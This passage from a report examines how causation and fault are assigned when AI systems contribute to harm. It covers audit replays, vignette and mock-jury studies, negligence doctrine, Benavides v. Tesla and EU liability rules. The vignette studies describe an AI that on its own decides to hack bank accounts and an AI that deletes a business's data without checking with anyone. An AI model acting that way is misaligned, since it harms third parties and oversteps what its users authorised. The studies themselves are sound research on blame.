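The first is that investigators can re-run every component exactly. This is possible for models that a company runs on its own machines under strict conditions, but generally not for models that it uses over the internet. For those, the system falls back on repeated runs and statistics. Exact replay is also easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. So agreement between replays doesn't prove that they match the original run.

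The second assumption is that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside those messages, the system failed to attribute some responsibility but did not assign it to anyone innocent. The hospital's pharmacist would be a harder case, since a colleague might tell her in the corridor that the alarm catches everything.

The third is that nobody steals a signing key. The participants themselves may be as malicious as they like.

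The system also works only for harms that happen at a definite moment, so it can't handle a slow decline in somebody's health. The time it takes to search for causes roughly doubles with each additional candidate, from about a second for 8 candidates to a minute for 14.

### How an insider can frame a rule-following agent

Malicious insiders can't forge the record, but *AUDITA* includes a proof that they can turn an innocent participant into a real cause of the harm. Suppose someone programs a hospital's ordering software to multiply doses by ten only when a particular nurse logs in. She logs in as her job requires, and a patient gets an overdose. The overdose would not have happened without her login, so her login is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1, and an honest replay would confirm it.

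Insiders can also frame someone without reacting to anything that person does. They take a harm that was going to happen whatever anyone did, and change the situation so that one participant could prevent it but doesn't know this. The harm still happens, but it now depends on what that participant did.

In all 600 simulated attacks of these two kinds, the victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1. Audita never found the victim culpable, because a finding of culpability requires evidence that the victim's own conduct broke a rule. It also identified the attacker in every case by determining whose departure from normal behaviour had made the victim decisive.

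This is a strong argument against assigning blame by causal score alone. It applies to all the measures in this section, including the Shapley value, which would also give the nurse a positive share.

Separating duty from causation has a drawback, however. An agent can follow every rule, make an honest mistake and cause serious harm. *AUDITA* proves that, where such mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the record can clear every rule-following agent and also catch every wrong answer that caused harm. Audita clears the agent. That may be fair to the agent, but it leaves no one culpable for the patient's losses.

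The finding of culpability is also only as sound as the rules registered beforehand. When the researchers kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on who was culpable flipped in 69.8% of incidents.

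## How people assign blame between humans and AI systems

An investigator chooses which causes an incident report names, and in American negligence trials jurors usually set each party's percentage of the legal fault. Neither decision follows a formula. If people judge humans and machines differently for the same conduct, that difference will affect both decisions, however good the logs and replays are. Researchers study such judgments with vignettes, which are short invented cases in which participants rate or divide the blame.

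### A hacked bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran five vignette experiments with British and American participants for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the first, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system determined on its own that hacking bank accounts was the best way, and the bank and its clients lost millions. Participants rated how much each party had caused the harm, on separate scales from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 80 for the AI and 42 for the user.

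The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When the user explicitly told it to hack the bank, the ratings reversed, to 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. When the AI chose the goal as well as the means, the ratings were 78 for the AI and 48 for the user, almost the same as when it chose only the means. Participants apparently cared much more about who decided on the hacking than about who wanted the money.

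In the third experiment, another 160 people read versions with the roles swapped, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| What happened | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| AI tells a human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 |
| Human asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks for money, and a human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

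When the instruction was to hack the bank, participants rated the human as the bigger cause, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it. When one party chose the crime on its own, that party got the higher rating, but the rating was 93 for a human and 80 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, so an AI that follows a criminal order seems to have had less choice than a human who does.

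These ratings don't measure but-for causation. Participants also estimated, again from 0 to 100, how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hack, the estimates were nearly equal, at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI, but the causal ratings differed by 20 points. An investigator who asks colleagues how much an AI system "caused" an incident will probably get answers that mix the difference the system made with their views about intention and control.

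The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. In the fourth experiment, 159 people read about the developer too. In one version, the developer released the system even though tests had shown it could suggest attacks on banks, and the user then ordered the hack. In the other, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and the AI chose hacking by itself. The developer's causal ratings were 78 and 82, at or near the top in both versions. When the AI chose hacking, the user's rating was 38, down from 51 in the second experiment, while the AI's did not change significantly. The drop is surprising because this user had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

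In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI chose the means, the language model was rated 69 and the tool 78. The user's rating fell to 25, half of what it was when the vignette described a single AI system, although the user had done the same thing. The ratings come from different groups in separate experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop, though the drop is large. Describing the technology in more detail in an incident report could therefore make the person who used it look less important. In the hospital case, readers might think less about the pharmacist if the report listed the dosing model, the ordering screen and the alarm separately.

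### Blaming a party that can't bear fault

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues taught 199 American mock jurors to judge fault using simplified legal tests for lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each juror judged two of four cases, dividing 100% of the fault in each among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the AI system itself.

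Of the 190 jurors in this part of the analysis, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% of answers about an AI system that deleted a business's data, but in only 10% of answers about a harmful weight-loss plan. The researchers had written the weight-loss case so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and saw no separate fault in the company behind it. Jurors who thought everyday AI systems have something like a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

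The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Two jurors had started with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| Fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the deployer took over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
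| If the other shares grew in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Juror A's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

One way to measure shifts in blame is to assume that the deployer should take over the AI's 15 points, much as an employer answers for an employee. By this measure, Juror A moved 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user. But Juror A had only scaled up the other three shares proportionally until they totaled 100 (for example, 10/85 is 11.8%), so by the proportional measure, no blame moved to the victim or the user except by rounding.

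Juror B shifted 25 points of fault to the victim and the user by the first measure and about 17 by the second. The deployer ended up with less fault than before the AI was removed. Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the victim would recover $75,000 of a $100,000 loss under Juror B's new allocation, instead of $90,000.

Among the answers that had blamed the AI, blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 (73%) by the first measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the second. The 73% is striking only if you think the deployer should answer for everything the AI does, a position that Nguyen and colleagues discuss but don't commit to. The 27% is better evidence that some jurors became more inclined to blame the people involved. Even 27% may be somewhat high, because people often change their figures on a second attempt, and no comparison group repeated the task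 with the AI still on the list.

### The moral crumple zone

Users and operators sometimes take the blame for a system's failure even when no legal rule assigns it to them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, despite having had only limited control over it.

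One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. That mistake was fatal, but the aircraft's design made it harder to correct. The controls didn't show either pilot what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem, but this aircraft still had the old sensors.

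The French investigators cited the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses, while American news outlets led their stories with the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification rules, under which an autopilot worked correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot could have failed.

Human operators don't always take the blame when automation fails. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless a patient complained of pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and would not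 rule out charges against the operator. Early accounts are therefore especially suspect when the operator could see that something was wrong but had too little information or time to fix it.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. One drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. When only one made a mistake, participants gave that one most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the human.

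In the first study, with 786 people, a machine that drove into a pedestrian got an average rating of 68 out of 100 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, even though it behaved identically in both cases. The human backup got 73, according to the tables in an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). The hospital overdose has the same structure, since the tool made an error and the pharmacist failed to catch it.

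The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When both drivers erred, participants in each of the first two studies gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine. The gap was 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles. In a representative sample of 2,000 Americans it was under 3 points, a difference that would seldom affect a verdict.

People also tend to overestimate what a human backup can do. As *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* explains, people who supervise automation for long periods lose track of their surroundings and need time to recover, which an emergency may not allow. People even blame passengers who have no control. In the earlier version of the shared-driving paper, the occupant of a fully automated car got about 30 points. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution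 Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites the possible explanation that people expect occupants to foresee that the car might do harm.

### Studies in which people blame the machine more

By contrast, participants in two studies reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) blamed automated drivers more overall than human drivers for the same mistakes. The studies had 198 and 317 participants, who each read about either human or automated drivers that made mistakes alone. Participants assigned less blame when the situation was more difficult. In the second study, average blame fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple situations to 47 in complex ones.

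In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, participants likewise judged a human driver's choices in life-and-death dilemmas more permissible than an automated vehicle's, perhaps because people can more easily imagine themselves in the human's place. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites evidence for both patterns, including a study in which people thought crash victims deserved more compensation if automation had caused the crash.

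Part of the explanation is probably that the double-error cases offered someone else to blame, a human whose job was to step in, while Franklin and colleagues described only one driver. This can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and Levine's team found no reliable difference between humans and machines when only one driver erred. Autonomy may also matter, since a driverless car chooses how to drive, and Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI above the user when the AI had chosen the means.

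Franklin and colleagues considered whether people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better, but their participants thought the machines slightly more likely than humans to make a mistake. People might still hold machines to a higher standard. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more did blame them more, but trust explained only about 3% of the variation in blame. As a rough guide, an investigator should watch for too much blame on the human when a human was supervising the system, and on the system when it acted alone.

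### How far to trust invented cases

Vignette studies give participants facts that the parties to a real case would argue about. The mock jurors in Nguyen's experiment also worked alone, without lawyers or other jurors to persuade them. Carro and Lagnado used variations of a single crime, and Awad and Levine's team collected the data for their first studies in 2017, before most people had used a chatbot. The team notes that hypothetical cases seem to predict how people judge others better than how they behave themselves, which gives some support for using them to study blame. But people who follow news of a real crash also encounter upsetting details and other people's opinions.

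Rating a human and a machine differently isn't necessarily a mistake, either, since the pharmacist has a professional duty to check orders while a dosing tool has no duties. It is more worrying when a party's rating changes but its conduct doesn't, as happened with the machine that drove with a human backup and the user of the two-component AI.

### Checks for investigators

Before dividing the fault, the mock jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's blame factors, such as its duty and ability to prevent the harm. Their answers predicted the order of the shares fairly well but their sizes poorly. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these factors got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. Parties with identical answers got shares within 10 percentage points of each other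 only 37% of the time. A ranking of the parties based on such questions therefore deserves more confidence than any percentages.

People should give their reasons before assigning percentages of blame, because they can choose a number first and justify it afterwards. In the final round, Nguyen and colleagues showed the jurors how their percentages would affect compensation. Only a few jurors then moved a party across a legal threshold, and none of them mentioned the money in their explanations. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's claim, and gave almost the same reasons as before.

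These results suggest some precautions:

1. Fix the list of parties, and how finely to divide the AI system, before anyone rates anything. If the list includes the AI system and the law doesn't, record the allocation both with and without it, so that readers can see where its share went.
2. Score causes before fault. For each factor, write down how likely the harm would have been without it, and only then ask who had a duty to prevent the harm and who could have done so.
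3. Use at least two independent raters, as for mapping the causes. They shouldn't have read the press coverage or, where possible, know the outcome.
4. Give some raters a version in which the human and the AI system swap roles. If the causal scores change, the raters are probably reacting to who acted as well as to what happened.

Neither Carro and Lagnado nor Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steps like these make the judgments fairer. The role swap is the easiest to try, but it works only when a human could plausibly have done what the AI system did.

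## What the estimates can support in a liability claim

A patient who sues over the hospital overdose can't win just by proving that the AI tool caused it. In an American negligence claim, she must also prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was closely enough connected to her injury, and that she suffered a loss. Overdose rates and replays are mainly evidence of causation, and a court might use them only to decide whether the probability of causation is above 50%.

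### The steps of a claim

*Climate Change and Causation* (Minnerop and Otto, 2020) explains that courts in most countries separate two questions about causation. Factual causation is whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm, and courts usually settle it with the but-for test. Legal causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause, is whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. The tool's developer might argue that the pharmacist's approval broke the connection, but that argument would probably fail because a developer can easily foresee that a busy pharmacist will miss a mistake.

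Overdose rates are fairly direct evidence of legal causation under German law. Under the theory of adequate causation, a factor counts only if it raised the probability of that kind of harm by more than a negligible amount, as an objective observer would have judged it beforehand. A tool that quadruples the overdose rate on short-staffed nights would clearly meet this test.

Proof of causation doesn't show that the developer was at fault. In many product liability claims, the plaintiff has to prove a defect in the product rather than carelessness. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any intended or reasonably foreseeable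 use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

The risk-utility test also determines the baseline, p0. If the patient claims that the tool should have had a cap on large doses, p0 is the overdose rate with a tool that has such a cap.

Finally, if several parties are liable, the court has to apportion the damages among them or decide that each owes the whole sum.

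### The doubled-risk rule

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant's breach more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Civil-law countries such as Germany have no clear numerical threshold, and the evidence has to convince the court. In Florida, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced", according to the U.S. District Court for the state's Southern District.

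Some American courts accept a risk ratio above 2 as proof that the exposure more likely than not caused a particular case, because it gives an attributable fraction above 0.5. The best-known example is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), in which parents blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for birth defects. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, partly because their experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach two years later, though it said a doubled risk was not a strict test. New Jersey's highest court had already declined to make the number decisive in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer. It held that an expert may combine a smaller increase in risk with facts about the patient, such as the absence of other risk factors.

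The rule follows from the standard of proof, and it minimises mistakes when a court has only statistics. Suppose 12 patients sue, one for each overdose in 100,000 short-staffed orders, and the tool never prevents an overdose. In that case, the tool caused 9 of the 12 overdoses. Ruling for all the patients would produce three wrong decisions, compared with nine if the court ruled for none.

One objection to requiring a risk ratio above 2 is that the attributable fraction can understate how often an exposure causes harm, for instance when the exposure brings forward a harm that would have come later. A product with a risk ratio of 1.8 might have caused most of the cases among its users, but its maker would not have to pay damages under that rule.

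The rule also lets a small difference in the risk ratio decide the whole award. On a fully staffed night, the tool's risk ratio is exactly 2, so the patient gets nothing, but at 2.1 she would get full compensation. Rates based on 100,000 orders with the tool and 100,000 without it are too imprecise to distinguish 2 from 2.1. Even on short-staffed nights, where the difference is larger, the confidence interval for the fraction ran from 0.07 to 0.96. A court would have to decide whether the best estimate or the whole interval must exceed 0.5.

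More fundamentally, a group's statistics may be poor grounds for holding an individual liable. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. The probability that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, but hardly anyone thinks the organiser should be able to pick one at random and win a lawsuit against him.

The doubled-risk rule seems reasonable as a fallback but much less so as a requirement. In the hospital case, the log shows that the tool proposed the tenfold dose. If almost all doctors get the same order right when an investigator tests them, the patient should win on a fully staffed night too, whatever the average rates are.

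### When but-for proof fails

Courts have several ways to help a plaintiff who can't pass the but-for test, and each fits a different gap in the evidence.

The substantial-factor test deals with overdetermination. In the classic example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Minnerop and Otto report that some jurisdictions now treat each sufficient act as a factual cause. That rule would cover the two faulty dosing tools that propose the same overdose.

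English courts use material contribution to harm when a worker falls ill from exposure to a substance and only part of that exposure was unlawful. The worker can recover in full if the lawful ("innocent") and unlawful ("guilty") exposure together probably caused the illness, but neither would have been enough alone.

Material contribution to *risk* goes further. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after negligent exposure by several employers. No one could prove scientifically which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords allowed the workers to recover from any employer that had materially increased the risk, and Parliament later made each such employer liable for the full loss. A patient might want the same rule if one of three faulty AI tools deleted an allergy from her record and none of them kept logs.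 But Minnerop and Otto found in 2020 that English courts had not extended this rule to other kinds of cases.

Under market-share liability, each manufacturer pays in proportion to how much of the product it sold. The California Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case brought by women who had developed cancer years after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not identify which company had made the pills. Canadian legislation allows governments to recover smoking-related healthcare costs from tobacco companies by market share. The method suits interchangeable products, so it would probably work badly for AI models, which can have very different error rates.

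Loss of chance mostly arises in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (Washington State, 1983), a late cancer diagnosis had reduced a man's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so his family could not have won under the usual standard, but the court let the claim go ahead. Courts that accept this theory often award the lost percentage of full damages, which here would be 14%. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to award damages for loss of chance to a patient whose chance had fallen from 42% to 25%. The same question would arise if a tumour-detection system missed a tumour that was already hard to treat.

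Finally, a court can make damages proportional to the probability of causation. The Dutch Supreme Court did so in *Nefalit v. Karamus* (2006), a case about a smoker who had worked with asbestos and died of lung cancer. An expert estimated a 55% probability that asbestos had caused the cancer, and the employer had to pay 55% of the loss. Under the usual common-law standard, the employer would have had to pay for the whole loss at that probability.

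### A $1,000,000 overdose

Suppose the patient's loss is $1,000,000 and the court considers only causation. The party answerable for the tool would owe these amounts:

| Rule | Short-staffed night | Fully staffed night |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, above 50% | 0.75 passes, so $1,000,000 | 0.50 fails, so $0 |
| Damages follow the attributable fraction | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Damages follow the Shapley share | 5.5/12, or about $458,000 | 2/4, or $500,000 |

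On the short-staffed night, the Shapley calculation assigns $375,000 to short staffing and about $167,000 to the background risk. If the hospital pays the staffing share, the patient still bears the background share herself.

The $750,000 reflects a discount for doubt about whether the tool made the difference. Reading it as an estimate that the tool caused three-quarters of the injury would repeat the mistake researchers made with Hurricane Harvey's damage. That mistake is easier to avoid here because the order either leads to a serious overdose or doesn't.

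All the figures use a baseline with no tool. Under the risk-utility test, the patient would probably compare the tool with a capped version instead, and the fraction on the short-staffed night would then be 0.50. She would get $500,000 under the proportional rule and nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the choice of baseline can therefore determine whether she recovers the whole claim or nothing.

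### Paying for harm one may not have caused

Many lawyers object to proportional damages because a defendant may have to pay for a harm it didn't cause. If the tool never prevents an overdose, 3 of the 12 patients would have suffered one without it, but they would still receive $750,000 each. The other 9 would each receive $250,000 too little. On this view, tort law should correct a wrong one party did to another, and a payment for raising a risk is closer to a fine.

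The objection also applies to the all-or-nothing rule, under which those 3 patients would receive $1,000,000 each. Any rule that relies on statistics will sometimes compensate the wrong people. The main argument for proportional damages is that it gets the total right, which is what matters for deterrence:

| Per 100,000 orders | Short-staffed nights | Fully staffed nights |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm from the tool | $9 million | $2 million |
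| Total damages, all or nothing | $12 million | $0 |
| Total damages, proportional | $9 million | $2 million |

A developer has little financial reason to prevent errors on fully staffed nights if it expects to pay nothing for them. If it expects to pay for 12 overdoses when its tool added 9, it may withdraw a tool that is worth having.

The reply is persuasive about incentives, although it depends on every patient suing and on the rates being accurate, but it is weaker about compensation. If the tool caused all 12 overdoses and prevented 3 others, its net harm is still $9 million, but all 12 patients have a good claim to full damages. Tort law doesn't normally reduce a defendant's damages for injuries it spared other people.

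Dividing the damages by Shapley share would weaken deterrence, because the total for short-staffed nights would be $5.5 million, even though withdrawing the tool would prevent $9 million of harm. No division of a fixed sum can make the developer and the hospital each pay for all the harm they could have prevented, because those amounts add up to $17 million and the total loss is $12 million. A fault-based rule can partly avoid this problem. If the hospital can escape liability by staffing its pharmacy adequately, the developer may have to pay all the damages when the hospital does so. Likewise, the hospital may have to pay them all when the developer is not at fault.

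### What a finding of fault changes

American juries usually divide legal fault in percentages, and their figures can differ widely from any causal estimate. If the developer took reasonable care and the tool had no defect, the developer might owe nothing despite an attributable fraction of 0.75. If the developer had known about the tenfold errors and ignored them, a jury might assign it most of the fault. The hospital would usually be liable for its pharmacist's negligence as well as for failing to test the alarm.

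The victim's own fault can reduce or end the claim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* gives the example of a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss. She recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under the older rule of contributory negligence. Many US states have chosen a compromise in which the victim loses the whole claim only if her share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%.

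Other rules determine how much she can collect from each defendant. Suppose a jury finds the developer 30% at fault for the $1,000,000 overdose and the hospital 70%. Under several liability, the developer owes $300,000 and the hospital $700,000, and if either can't pay, the patient doesn't recover that share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1,000,000 from either one, which can then usually seek a contribution from the other. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of fault exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. With that threshold, she could collect the full amount from the hospital but only $300,000 from the developer.

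Because jurors who can't blame an AI system sometimes shift its share of the blame to the people involved, Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would help a victim if the blame moved to a user with no money, but it would not restore any damages she lost because the jury blamed her.

### Benavides v. Tesla

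On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and went through a stop sign at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo suffered serious injuries.

The evidence against the driver was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that kind of road. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash and that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. In three months, the car had suspended Autopilot 23 times because he was inattentive. He often got around these suspensions, which Tesla calls "strikeouts",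 by parking briefly and setting off again.

The evidence against Autopilot concerned how it behaved and how it affected McGee. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on this road. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, argued that the design encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot too much. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs also criticised the product's name.

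Nobody could know what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say he wouldn't have been using his phone, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The two sides disagreed about whether phones distract Autopilot users more often than other drivers, which is close to a dispute about p1 and p0. The judge still let the case go to trial because the plaintiffs did not have to rule out the possibility that McGee would have been distracted anyway. At that stage, they only had to show that a jury could reasonably find that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash.

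In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed only its share, about $42.6 million. Of that share, $19.5 million was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million was for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

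The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. To hold Tesla liable at all, the jury had to find causation more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. That finding is consistent with assigning Tesla 33% of the fault.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. But the plaintiffs didn't need to show that another car would have stopped, because part of their case was that a better-designed Autopilot would have kept McGee's attention on the road. Tesla's better argument is that the experts had no test or data to support this, so their opinions on causation were speculation.

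Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the judgment makes manufacturers insurers of reckless customers and will discourage new safety features. They add that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, and perhaps rear-end collisions. That is a fair objection to one alternative design, but it doesn't apply to limiting where drivers can use Autopilot.

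Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages counts, the reduced punitive award would be about $128 million. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

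### New rules in Europe and Colorado

The European Union has made it easier to prove causation in claims over defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

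A plaintiff who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. For the hospital's patient, a disclosure order could be the only way to obtain the tool's logs and test results.

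The directive also has two presumptions about causation:

- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the plaintiff may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The directive lists explaining the inner workings of an AI system as an example of excessive difficulty. The defendant can rebut either presumption. In the hospital case, a proven fault in how the tool reads units would typically lead to tenfold overdoses, so the developer would have to show that the overdose had another cause. On a fully staffed night, when the overall rates leave the probabilities evenly balanced, the patient would lose in Florida if she had no other evidence, but might well win under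 the directive.

A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The developer would therefore owe the patient full compensation despite the pharmacist's approval and the silent alarm, and could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. A victim's own fault can still reduce or defeat her claim. If several companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, their liability is joint and several. The alarm's maker could be one of them, since a manufacturer is also responsible for defects in software updates under its control.

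The directive doesn't normally apply to a hospital that only uses the tool, so a claim against the hospital would depend on national law. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive (2022) would have helped with such claims by having courts presume, under certain conditions, a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce one. The plaintiff would still have had to prove that the output or failure caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

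A 2026 Colorado law that replaces the state's earlier AI Act has a rule for dividing liability between developers and deployers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* explains that the rule divides it by relative fault and covers state discrimination claims over important decisions that automated technology materially influenced. It could apply to a company that used a biased CV-screening system to reject applicants, but not to the hospital overdose. The rule has no formula, so a court would still have to decide how to compare a developer's biased training data with an employer's failure to check the results.

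### Lessons from climate lawsuits

Climate lawsuits are probably the best test so far of whether courts will accept attribution by probability. Minnerop and Otto argue that the but-for test, which requires a cause to be strictly necessary, excludes too many causes. For example, one study found that human emissions had made an Argentine heatwave in 2013–2014 five times more likely, and that the European Union's emissions accounted for 37% of that increase. Such a result would be of little use in a court that applies the but-for test strictly.

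They propose that courts also consider sustenance, an idea from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. A factor sustains an effect if it can maintain the effect even when certain other things change. Neither of the two faulty dosing tools was necessary for the overdose, but each would have kept the wrong order in front of the pharmacist even if the other had worked. Sustenance explains well why both tools are causes, but it doesn't determine how much either developer should pay.

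Their main example is a lawsuit by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer whose house lies below a glacial lake. He sued the German energy company RWE, asking it to pay 0.47% of the cost of flood protection, the share of global emissions that a report attributed to it. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 because, with so many emitters, it could not conclude that the flood risk would disappear without RWE's emissions.

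In May 2025, the appeals court in Hamm took a different view of the law but also dismissed the claim. It held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for its share of the cost of preventing climate damage, even though many others contributed. Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%. The decision supports proportional liability for a small contribution to a large harm. But it concerned protection against future damage to property, so it is a weaker precedent for someone seeking compensation for a past injury.

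In climate cases, courts have accepted the science more readily than they have ordered companies to pay. Dutch courts found a causal link between emissions and climate impacts in *Urgenda*, a case about government policy. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that a causal link between a state's conduct and climate harm may be harder to establish than one for local pollution, but not impossible. Kysar and Soparkar (2023) report in *Applying Attribution* that the US Supreme Court has accepted the basic finding that humans are warming the climate, while American lawsuits for damages have mostly stalled in procedural disputes. No court appears to have made a company pay damages for a particular disaster on the basis of an attribution study.

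Deciding who is responsible is a bigger obstacle to a liability claim than a lack of figures. Wehner (2023) tells judges in *Drawing the Causal Chain* that scientists can now estimate the fraction of an extreme event's cost, in dollars or lives, that is due to climate change. But a court also has to decide whether to count emissions against an oil company or its customers. In *City of New York v. Chevron*, a federal appeals court pointed out that everyone who uses gas or electricity contributes to global warming. According to Kysar and Soparkar, plaintiffs reply that the companies deceived the public, which makes the customers seem less responsible. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* made a similar argument when they blamed Tesla's marketing for McGee's trust in Autopilot.

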